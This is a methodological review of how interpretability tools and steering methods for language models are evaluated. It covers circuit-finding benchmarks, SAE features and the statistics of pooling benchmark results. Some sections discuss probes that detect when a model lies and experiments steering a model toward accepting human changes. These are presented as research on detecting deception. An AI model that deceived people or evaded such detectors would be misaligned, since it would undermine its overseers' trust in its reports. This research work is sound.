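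*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier honesty tests, including TruthfulQA, because they can mislabel ignorance as lying. A model that repeats a misconception it believes is mistaken rather than lying, so a good lie detector should not flag it. To filter out such cases, von Klinski and colleagues asked the ordinary assistant each question five times and dropped the questions where it disagreed with the facts. Liu and colleagues had no such filter and acknowledge that gaps in the model's knowledge add noise to their labels.

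One detector may not suit every kind of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on short factual statements and tests them on ten deception datasets. It compares the probe with the best average score against the best probe for each dataset, chosen after running every probe on that dataset. The per-dataset results give an upper limit on what specialised detectors could achieve, because someone monitoring a model in use would have to choose a probe before knowing which would perform best.

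An AUC also doesn't show whether one threshold would work across datasets, because it compares scores only within a dataset. Suppose a probe scores false answers 1 and true answers 2 on one dataset, and 4 and 5 on another. Its AUC is 1 on both, but a threshold of 1.5, which is perfect for the first, would label every false answer in the second as true. The BERT experiment shows that activations from different datasets can lie far apart, so such shifts are plausible. Liu and colleagues report accuracy with a fixed threshold, which is a harder test than an AUC. Von Klinski and colleagues average AUCs over the 15 characters, so their results don't show whether one threshold would work for all of them.

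### Scoring circuits

A circuit is a set of a model's components and connections thought to carry out a particular task. In most papers on finding circuits, researchers tested one or two tasks with scores they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with one track for circuits and another for individual variables, such as the carried digit in an addition.

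The circuit track has four tasks:

- completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt
- answering school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC)

The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, plus a small model with a known circuit. Not every model does every task, since there is little to explain if a model can't do the task. For example, GPT-2 Small got only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions right.

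To test a circuit, the researchers keep its connections as they are and replace everything else with the values that the model computes for an altered question. They then measure how well the original behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

The quantity m is the logit of the answer to the original question minus the logit of the answer to the altered question, and a circuit is "empty" when everything in the model has been replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.8.

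A larger circuit is usually more faithful but explains less, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plot it as a curve. They compute two scores from it, the area under the curve (CPR, where higher is better) and the area between the curve and 1 (CMD, where lower is better).

The two scores can disagree. If a circuit leaves out components that hurt the model's performance, it can have a faithfulness of 1.3. This raises CPR, because the circuit does the task better than the model, but worsens CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CPR suits researchers who want to find the parts that help with a task, while CMD suits those who want to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

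Both scores give little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included every connection would have a CMD of 0.75, which is about what random circuits get. A method that failed with 1% of the connections and succeeded perfectly with 2% would score about 0.015, which is nearly as good as the score of a method that succeeded at both sizes. Readers interested in very small circuits need the curve itself.

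### Which circuit methods did best

The direct way to measure a connection's importance is to replace its value with the one from the altered question and see how much m changes. This takes a separate run for each connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching instead estimates the change in m by multiplying the change in the value by the gradient, the rate at which m responds to a small change in the value. Suppose m = a², and the value a rises from 0 to 2. The true change in m is 4, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two values. The gradients at 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 average 2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct change, 4.

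The first four columns of the table are CMD scores, where lower is better. The last column is an AUC for identifying the connections of the known circuit, where higher is better.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
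| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Exact replacement | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested | not tested | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients over inputs did best overall. However, ordinary attribution patching did better on both Llama tasks in the table.

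Exact replacement scored best on GPT-2 but did badly on Qwen, possibly because it is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately. If either of two connections is enough for the task, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the task requires at least one of them.

The evaluation's design favours some methods. It tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it with values from altered questions, and methods that used the same kind of replacement to find the circuit beat those that used average values, as Mueller and colleagues expected. The order might have been different if the test had used average values.

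### SAE features against ordinary neurons

MIB's second track starts from a hypothesis about how the model does a task. For example, the model might add 17 and 25 as a person would, by carrying a one from the first column. Researchers propose where in its activations the model stores the carry, then swap in the values from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If they are right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. They count how often such swaps change the output as the hypothesis predicts.

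This test compares five ways of choosing what to swap in an activation. The simplest swaps the whole activation. Three others learn which neurons, principal components (PCA) or SAE features to swap. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions specifically for the variable. The table shows the percentage of swaps that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. RAVEL is a set of questions about cities.

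| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, easy ARC, Llama | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the right option, simple multiple choice, Llama | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city, RAVEL, Gemma | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city, RAVEL, Llama | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried digit, Llama | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

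SAE features generally did no better than the neurons they are supposed to improve on, which fits their poor steering results in AxBench. Mueller and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they rank SAE features above only the whole activation, since PCA did worse than SAE features on several variables.

The comparison also covers only one use of SAEs. The researchers named each variable in advance, and DAS learned its directions from examples of that variable. The SAEs were public ones that others had trained on general text, although each mask learned from examples which features to use. An SAE may still help someone who doesn't know what to look for, but MIB doesn't test that. According to Mueller and colleagues, an earlier benchmark called SAEBench evaluates only SAEs, while MIB compares them with other ways of dividing up an activation.

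A high score in this track can also be uninformative. On the science questions, swapping the whole activation changed the answer as predicted in 100% of cases at the best layer, because the swap transfers everything in the activation, including the answer. This result doesn't show which part of the activation holds the answer, and the method does much worse when the test requires separating the answer from its position.

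Low scores are also ambiguous. On Gemma, every method scored at chance on the carried digit. The methods may have missed the variable, or Gemma may add numbers without carrying. Nobody knows how Gemma adds, so these results can't show which explanation is right.

### Models with known circuits

One solution is to test methods on models whose workings researchers have chosen. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made 86 such models, all small transformers, in *INTERPBENCH*. For 85 of them, they used an existing tool, Tracr, to compile a simple program into a transformer that carries out the program's steps. Most weights in a compiled model are zero, unlike those in ordinary language models, so a method that works on compiled models might fail on others. For each program, they therefore trained a new model to follow the same steps.

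The new model is trained to meet three goals. It must give the right outputs. If the researchers swap a value inside the intended circuit, the output must change as the program specifies. If they swap a value outside the circuit, the output must stay the same. An earlier training method lacked the third goal. Without it, the intended circuit could compute 3x + 2 while one component outside it adds x and another subtracts x. The model would still give the right outputs and pass the swap tests inside the circuit, but a method that correctly flagged the two extra components would be scored as wrong on the benchmark.

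When a model's circuit is known, researchers can count how many of its parts a method finds and how many it adds by mistake. They can't get these counts from faithfulness, because two different circuits may preserve a model's behaviour equally well. On 16 of these models, Gupta and colleagues found that a method called ACDC clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). The same comparison had been unclear on ordinary models. Attribution patching was competitive with ACDC when it used integrated gradients, but did poorly without them.

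In exchange, the models are less realistic. Each does one narrow task, and the one that completes sentences with names has six layers, four attention heads per layer and activations with 64 entries. Gupta and colleagues found that when components were removed, their models behaved more like normally trained models than compiled models did. But the normally trained models were trained on the same simple tasks, so this result gives little information about large language models. Gupta and colleagues also left out SAEs because a model with a single task has too few features to need the overlapping storage that SAEs are meant to untangle.

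Results on known and unknown circuits don't match well. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly on InterpBench but was competitive on most of MIB's larger models. In MIB's results, information flow routes tied with the best overall method at 0.71 on the known circuit but did far worse on every ordinary model. The known-circuit result covers only one model and one task, so it could be unrepresentative. Alternatively, a method that is good at finding a clean, deliberately installed circuit may be bad at finding the messier ones that ordinary training produces. Testing many known circuits of increasing size and complexity would help decide between these explanations.

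### Why a single ranking would mislead

A probe gives each output a score, a circuit method selects connections, and an SAE provides a vocabulary for describing activations. A probe's AUC of 0.9 and a circuit's CMD of 0.1 measure different things, even if they are converted to a common scale. Mueller and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for each track. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes a five-dimension framework for judging interpretability claims.

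Methods that produce the same kind of output can require different inputs. DAS requires a hypothesis and examples of the variable, while researchers can train an SAE without either. Ranking the two by accuracy on known variables therefore favours DAS, which is given more information. That comparison is right for someone who wants to confirm a specific hypothesis. Someone searching for unexpected behaviour would want to know how many real mechanisms each method finds without that information, but neither MIB nor InterpBench measures this for SAEs.

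## How can results from several benchmarks be combined?

The results of one steering method on several benchmarks are easier to combine than scores for different kinds of explanation, because each result is a gain in percentage points. For example, Li and colleagues fitted Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) on TruthfulQA, and it raised LLaMA-7B's scores by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.45 on MMLU. These gains are fairly good evidence that ITI helped on those three multiple-choice tests, but weak evidence about how it would do on a fourth.

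### The error of a gain on one benchmark

Suppose researchers score a model on the same n questions with and without steering. Let b be the number of questions that steering changes from wrong to right, and c the number that it changes from right to wrong. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from having these questions and not others like them, is

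SE = √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n

This follows from scoring each question +1 if steering corrected the answer, −1 if it made a correct answer wrong and 0 if neither happened. The average score is (b − c)/n, and the average squared score is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, and the standard error is the square root of the variance divided by n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a more general form of this paired comparison for any two models that answer the same questions.

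For example, if steering raises a score from 50% to 55% on 500 questions, with b = 60 and c = 35, the standard error is √(95 − 1.25)/500, or 1.9 points. The 95% range (1.96 standard errors either way) is 1.2 to 8.8 points. If we treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the same gain would look like possible noise.

An older test, described in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, uses the same two counts to calculate z = (b − c)/√(b + c), which is 2.6 in this example. The (b − c)² term drops out of the variance because the test assumes the true gain is zero. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* notes that researchers usually use one variance formula for the test and another for the range.

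Li and colleagues don't report b and c for ITI, so readers have to treat the steered and unsteered scores, p₁ and p₂, as independent samples. The standard error of their difference is then √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

| Multiple-choice test | Gain (points) | Questions | Standard error (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (25.7% to 28.8%) | 3.1 | 817 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
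| Natural Questions | 4.7 | 3,610 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| TriviaQA | 1.5 | 3,610 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 4.45 | 14,042 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

We assume that the TriviaQA row covers the 3,610 questions later reused in the TruthFlow experiments, and that the MMLU row covers the full test set. The TruthfulQA scores come from the experiment that compared several steering directions.

The missing counts matter for TruthfulQA but not for Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, steering produced a net gain of about 170 right answers. Even in the least favourable case, where steering made all 1,682 previously right answers wrong and corrected 1,852 others, the gain would be 2.9 standard errors. On TruthfulQA, the net gain was about 25 answers, which would reach 1.96 standard errors only if steering changed the correctness of 163 answers or fewer.

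In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. This approximation gives 1.5 points for TruthfulQA, so the gain is about 2.0 standard errors. The true standard error may be smaller, since a steered model probably resembles its unsteered version more than two separate models resemble each other. But Li and colleagues searched for the best steering strength on TruthfulQA, which inflates the gain by an unknown amount. The multiple-choice gain on the source benchmark is therefore borderline.

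### Errors that the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but they often aren't, for example when a benchmark has several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. Miller's example is MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. If steering had the same effect on all ten versions of a problem, the 2,500 questions would carry only as much information as 250, and the true standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times what the formula gives. In practice the versions agree only partly, so the increase is smaller. Using actual models' scores, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on MGSM and by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test.

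The same problem arises when researchers test steering on reworded prompts, because five paraphrases of 200 questions are not 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also includes a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. A steering study could do this by running the unsteered model twice and checking that the analysis finds no gain between the two runs. If it does find one, the analysis is flawed.

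When a model writes its answers, random sampling adds noise because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers can average this noise away by collecting several answers per question. Wang gives the example of a model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. With separate samples and one answer per problem, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

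Some researchers avoid the noise by making the model always choose its most probable answer. Miller advises against this, and his reasoning also applies to multiple-choice scores such as ITI's. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a set of true/false questions. Those probabilities have a variance of 1/12. Marking each question right or wrong, according to which answer is more probable, triples the variance to 1/4. Using the probabilities directly would give a more precise estimate from the same questions, although it would measure something slightly different.

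*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of ITI's results, its gain on Natural Questions would be 1.6 to 2.4 standard errors instead of 4. The correction is probably too large here, because ITI's multiple-choice tests involve no judge and no random sampling of answers. But they use only one prompt, and the standard error doesn't include how much the results would vary with other prompts.

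Researchers can also work out beforehand whether a benchmark has enough questions. Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% level comes to roughly

n = 7.85 × (share of answers that change − gain²) / gain²

If steering changes 10% of the answers, detecting a true gain of 1.5 points takes about 3,500 questions. A benchmark the size of TruthfulQA would usually miss it.

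### Do the gains point the same way?

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to count the gains and losses. If steering had no effect, each score would be equally likely to rise or fall, so the probability of four gains out of four would be (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. This is the one-sided p-value of the sign test, the probability of a result at least this favourable if there were no effect, and it is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. ITI has four multiple-choice gains if we include TruthfulQA, but Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA to choose the steering strength, so the chance of a gain there was above one half. The three transfer benchmarks alone give a p-value of 0.125.

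The p-value is this high even though the MMLU gain is nearly eight standard errors, because the sign test's sample size is the number of benchmarks. With four benchmarks, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however large the gains are. A one-sided test requires five gains out of five, or at least seven gains if there is one loss.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which takes some account of the size of each change. The test ranks the changes from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the losses. A small total means the losses were few and minor. If a method's changes on six benchmarks are +6, +4.5, +4, +3, +2 and −0.5, the loss has rank 1, so the total is 1. Only two of the 64 ways to assign signs to six ranks give a total that low, so the p-value is 2/64 = 0.03. The sign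 test gives 0.11. If the loss were 8 points instead of 0.5, it would have rank 6, and the Wilcoxon p-value would rise to 0.22, while the sign test's would stay the same.

With four gains and no losses, the Wilcoxon test also gives 0.0625, so it can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with so few benchmarks. Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant in a two-sided test at that level, but the exact two-sided probability is 0.0625, so the table seems to hold one-sided values. His example of 11 wins on 14 datasets has a two-sided p-value of 0.057, not below 0.05 as he reports.

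Many researchers would use a t-test on the gains instead. Demšar objects that the test assumes normally distributed gains, which nobody can check with a handful of datasets, and that one extreme value can distort the result. For example, gains of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 give a t-value of about 12. Changing the last gain to 20 lowers the t-value to 1.2, so the evidence for the method looks weaker even though the method did better.

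### On how many benchmarks is the effect established?

A low p-value from any of these tests shows that the method tends to help, but not on which benchmarks. Testing each benchmark separately and counting those with a p-value below 0.05 is unreliable, as Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. With 100 independent benchmarks and no real effect on any of them, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

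Their alternative, replicability analysis, finds the largest number u for which the data support an effect on at least u of the N benchmarks. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. The Bonferroni version multiplies the u-th p-value by N − u + 1 and compares the result with 0.05, starting from u = 1 and stopping at the first failure. For p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20:

| Claim | Calculation | Result | Supported at 0.05? |
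|---|---|---|---|
| At least one benchmark | 4 × 0.001 | 0.004 | Yes |
| At least two | 3 × 0.01 | 0.03 | Yes |
| At least three | 2 × 0.03 | 0.06 | No |
| All four | 1 × 0.20 | 0.20 | No |

A plain count would give three successes, but the analysis supports only two. Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure for identifying which benchmarks succeeded, and here it selects the two with the smallest p-values.

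Another version, based on Fisher's method, multiplies p-values, so several weak results can add up to a strong one. When testing for an effect on at least three benchmarks, it combines p-values of 0.03 and 0.20 into 0.037, which would support the claim. But it requires the benchmarks to be independent. In a simulation with no real effects and some correlated datasets, Fisher's version claimed too many successes 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni. Bonferroni is the safer choice for truthfulness research because its benchmarks often share questions, writers or scoring flaws.

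For ITI, the standard errors above give one-sided p-values far below 0.001 for MMLU and Natural Questions, about 0.015 for TriviaQA and about 0.08 for TruthfulQA. The Bonferroni version supports a gain on three of the four benchmarks, since 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. The exception is TruthfulQA, where Li and colleagues found the direction. The TriviaQA result is fragile, because a two-sided test would double its p-value and support a gain on only two benchmarks. The counts b and c might make the results for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA clearer.

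Demšar argues against counting only significant wins. If method A beat method B on all 1,000 datasets in a comparison, but never by a significant margin, the count would be zero, yet nobody would attribute 1,000 wins to luck. Dror and colleagues in effect accept this point, since Fisher's version can support an effect on more benchmarks than have significant results of their own. In one of their comparisons of grammar parsers, only two of seven datasets had p-values below 0.05, but Fisher's version supported an effect on at least five, without reliably identifying which ones.

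### Predicting the gain on a new benchmark

None of these tests predicts what a method would do on a benchmark that nobody has tried. A random-effects model does, by assuming that the true gain varies from one benchmark to the next:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the measured gain on benchmark i, μ is the average gain over all benchmarks of the relevant kind, uᵢ is benchmark i's true gain minus μ, and eᵢ is the sampling error. The standard deviation of uᵢ, usually written τ, measures heterogeneity.

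ITI's three transfer gains average 3.55 points, with a variance of 3.17. Subtracting the average squared standard error, about 0.73, leaves 2.43 for real variation between benchmarks, so the standard deviation of that variation, τ, is about 1.6 points. Some of it probably comes from TriviaQA, where the unsteered model left little room for improvement.

For a rough prediction, we can treat the three gains as a simple sample with a standard deviation s of 1.78. The 95% range for the gain on one new benchmark, called a prediction interval, is

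3.55 ± 4.30 × 1.78 × √(1 + 1/3) = −5.3 to 12.4

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The data are compatible with a true standard deviation from 0.9 to 11 points. The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation of the new benchmark, and the 1/3 accounts for the uncertainty about the average.

The same three gains lead to very different ranges, depending on the claim:

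| Claim about ITI on LLaMA-7B | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|
| Average gain on these three benchmarks, with new questions of the same kinds | 2.6 to 4.5 |
| Average gain over all benchmarks like these | −0.9 to 8.0 |
| Gain on one new benchmark like these | −5.3 to 12.4 |

If a paper pooled the questions and reported only the narrowest range, that range would be correct for the paper's own benchmarks, but readers could easily mistake it for a prediction of results on theirs.

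Testing more benchmarks narrows the prediction interval only up to a point. If ten benchmarks had the same average and spread, the interval would be −0.7 to 7.8. Even with an unlimited number of benchmarks, it would still be about 0.1 to 7.0, because more testing gives a more precise estimate of the average but doesn't reduce how much the gains vary between benchmarks.

Recent guidance draws a similar distinction for questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose analysing benchmark results with mixed models, a family that includes the random-effects model above. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, explains in its summary, *New Report*, that "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions.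 The ranges for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim about new benchmarks generalizes further, so it needs an even wider range.

Researchers who use mixed models have to check which quantities the model allows to vary. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a comparison of methods for predicting how long until an event occurs, includes a random intercept for each dataset because some datasets are harder than others. Letting a method's advantage differ between datasets also requires a random slope. Suppose steering moves one benchmark from 40 to 45 and another from 80 to 78. Random intercepts account for the different starting scores, 40 and 80, and random slopes account for the different changes, +5 and −2. A model with only random intercepts would give an average gain of 1.5 and treat the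 difference between the two changes as noise. *AI Cartography* (2026) includes both random intercepts and random slopes in a model of how benchmark scores rise with model size.

### Why benchmarks are rarely a random sample

The prediction interval assumes that the tested benchmarks are a random sample from the population that the claim covers. Miller makes the same assumption about questions, where it is easier to accept because the questions in a benchmark usually come from one process that could have produced more. Researchers choose benchmarks that are popular, free, easy to score and suited to their method, rather than drawing them at random from all possible benchmarks.

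Li and colleagues chose varied datasets, which is sensible for testing transfer. But they didn't sample the datasets at random, and all three tests were multiple-choice.

ITI's three losses on written answers in the later TruthFlow experiments, of 5.5 to 11 points, all fall below the prediction interval, while the later multiple-choice results on MMLU fall inside it. The model and the scoring rule also changed, so this isn't a fair test of the interval, but a reader who assumed it covered new benchmarks with written answers would have been wrong in all three cases.

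Dependence between benchmarks can make the interval too narrow. If five benchmarks reuse the same questions, for example, their gains will be similar and the estimate of τ will be too small. The calculation above is therefore best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty. It shows that even under the generous assumption that the benchmarks are independent, three gains don't rule out a loss on the next one.

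### One number for several benchmarks

Developers who have to choose between methods often want a single figure. Suppose two steering methods have these gains:

| Benchmark | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +4 |
| 2 | +9 | +3 |
| 3 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | 0 | +3 |
| 5 | −7 | +1 |
| Average | +3.0 | +2.6 |
| Median | +1 | +3 |
| Lower quartile | 0 | +2 |
| Worst case | −7 | +1 |

Method A has the better average despite losing 7 points on benchmark 5. Method B does better on every other summary. A is the better choice for someone who will run the model on an even mix of all five kinds of question. B is the better choice for someone who doesn't know what users will ask, or for whom a loss matters more than an equal gain.

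An average also assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth a point on another. Demšar considers averages over unrelated datasets close to meaningless for this reason. ITI's results show how the choice of unit can change which benchmark appears to improve most. Li and colleagues describe the improvement on MMLU as stronger than those on the other two benchmarks. This is true if we divide each gain by the unsteered score, which gives 12% for MMLU and 10% for Natural Questions, but not if we use percentage points or the share of errors removed. Pooling all the questions would implicitly give MMLU the most weight, because it would supply about two-thirds of them.

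Reporting a method's worst result across benchmarks keeps losses from being hidden, but the worst result tends to fall as researchers add benchmarks. If a method truly gains 2 points on every benchmark and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the worst of four results will be around 0 on average. The worst of 20 will be around −1.7, which looks like a loss even though the method improved on every benchmark. Researchers can account for this by reporting a margin of error for the worst result, adjusted for the number of benchmarks.

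Quantiles such as the lower quartile are less sensitive to a single bad measurement than the worst case is, but they need a reasonable number of benchmarks. With 40 datasets, as in the steerability experiments by Tan and colleagues, about four datasets fall below the 10th percentile, whereas with only four benchmarks the 10th percentile is little more than the worst case.

Pass-or-fail gates, like those in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, prevent a large gain on one measure from offsetting a loss on another. If the gate were "no loss of more than 2 points", method B would pass and method A would fail. Gates suit release decisions, but they discard the size of the effect. A loss of 2.1 points fails and a loss of 1.9 passes, even when the standard error is larger than the 0.2-point difference.

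### Choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores

All of these calculations assume that researchers fixed the list of benchmarks in advance. Suppose a method does nothing, and a researcher tests it on ten benchmarks and reports four on which the score rose. The probability that at least four of ten scores rise by luck is 83%. Readers who see only those four will calculate a p-value of 0.0625.

The choice of benchmarks can change a ranking even if nobody hides a result. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed on several common sets of machine-learning benchmarks that picking different tasks could significantly change which algorithm looked better. The same is true of the invented gains above: of the ten ways to choose three of the five benchmarks, method A has the higher average in five and method B in the other five.

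Comparing many methods makes false positives more likely. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ at the 0.05 level. Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Follow-up tests then identify which methods differ, and they can detect smaller differences when researchers make only the comparisons they need. In his example, which tests an original algorithm and three modified versions on 14 datasets, average ranks had to differ by 1.25 if he compared every pair, but only by 1.16 if he compared just the modified versions with the original. The best version ranked 1.18 ahead of the original, a difference that was significant only with the smaller set of comparisons.

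Similar tools now exist for language models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to more than two models, and the software library *evalci* (2026) handles paired questions, grouped questions and corrections for multiple tests. A correction works only if it covers every comparison the researchers made, including those with benchmarks, steering strengths and scoring rules they left out of the paper.

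## How much evidence does a general claim need, and how should it be reported?

Gains on all three of the other benchmarks tested are enough to conclude that Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) helped LLaMA-7B on some multiple-choice tests besides TruthfulQA, but far too few to conclude that it makes language models more truthful. The broader claim also covers written answers, other datasets and other models, each of which needs its own evidence.

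### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim about steering | Least evidence that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It raises the score on one benchmark | A gain on unused questions, with settings fixed beforehand, a 95% range above zero, and a smaller gain from random vectors of the same length | A range that rules out any gain worth having, or random vectors that do as well |
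| It improves one concept across datasets | Clear gains from the same vector and strength on at least two datasets from other sources that don't share a wording or scoring cue | A clear loss on a dataset that the claim covers, or gains that disappear once researchers remove a shared cue |
| It works across answer formats | Clear gains for one model on the same questions, both as multiple choice and as written answers | A gain in one format and a clear loss in the other |
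| It works across models | Gains in most models from a list fixed beforehand, covering several unrelated families, with one rule for choosing settings | Gains in only one family, or clear losses in many models |
| It beats prompting after side effects | A larger effect than a well-written prompt on the same questions, with no more damage on a list of side effects fixed beforehand | A prompt with at least as large an effect and less damage |

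One dataset where steering clearly hurts performance is enough to refute the claim that it helps on every dataset of that kind, but not the claim that it usually helps. "Improves truthfulness across benchmarks" could mean either, so a paper should specify which claim it makes.

An uncertain gain doesn't refute the claim that steering helps. If steering raises a benchmark score by 1 point with a 95% range of −3 to 5, the true effect could be a useful gain or a loss. If the range is instead −0.5 to 1.5, researchers can rule out a gain of 2 points. They therefore need to decide beforehand how large a gain would matter.

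Combining two supported claims can suggest a broader one that hasn't been tested. Suppose a vector improves both multiple-choice and written answers on one model, and the same procedure improves multiple-choice answers on nine others. These results don't show that the procedure improves written answers on those nine.

None of this evidence would show that a vector is the model's own variable for truth. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts break down into the SAE features for the same concepts. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The vectors may not encode the concepts, or the SAE features may represent them poorly, as the features' weak steering results in AxBench suggest.

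Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that authors making a causal claim about a model's internals say that it is causal, name the strategy for establishing it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For example, a paper on a truth vector might assume that the vector doesn't simply make the model more cautious. Researchers could test this by counting refusals, and would have to withdraw the claim about truth if refusals rose sharply. Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in the ten interpretability papers they checked. Two coders also found none in 30 papers, although some of their other counts depended on the coding rules.

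### What the published advice asks for

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, recommend that a test of steering should have four properties:

- It uses open-ended generation, in a context like the one where people will use the model.
- It considers the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, as well as the text it writes.
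- It allows comparisons across behaviours.
- It includes an informative baseline.

To illustrate the first property, they steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards corrigibility, meaning here that it accepts changes humans make to it. They then asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. The steered model authorised the change when the prompt included the options "Yes" and "No", but without them it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. The example uses one question and one sampled answer per format, so it only shows that the problem can occur. The later losses from ITI on written answers are stronger evidence, although the model changed there too.

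Their example for the second property concerns myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. They asked a steered model whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait, but the word that decided the answer, "latter", had a probability of only 0.39, while words pointing to the earlier car, such as "immediate" and "shorter", totaled about 0.56. Another sample could easily have gone the other way, so a researcher who read only this answer would have seen an apparent failure and missed most of the effect.

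The third property rules out scores that suit only one behaviour. Counting words such as "bride" and "wedding" can measure whether a vector makes a model talk about weddings, but no similar list exists for honesty. The fourth property uses the unsteered model as the baseline. Pres and colleagues focus on cases where this model is least likely to show the target behaviour, because steering can add little where the model already shows it.

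In their own test, the researchers used 50 prompts for each of three datasets. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each prompt, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it, and the researchers measured how steering changed a rescaled log-likelihood of each. On the hardest quarter of the examples, ITI raised this value by 0.08 for truthful continuations and lowered it by the same amount for untruthful ones. A vector for myopia lowered it by 0.05 for far-sighted continuations but also by 0.02 for myopic ones. A metric based only on the difference between the two would have shown a gain of 0.03, even though the vector made the intended behaviour less likely.

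Pres and colleagues acknowledge that this test doesn't fully meet its own first requirement, because GPT-4 wrote the text that the model scored. They also tested only one model. A quarter of 50 prompts is about 12, so without margins of error the smaller changes are hard to tell from noise. Their most widely useful advice may be to state what a steered model's output must look like for steering to count as a success.

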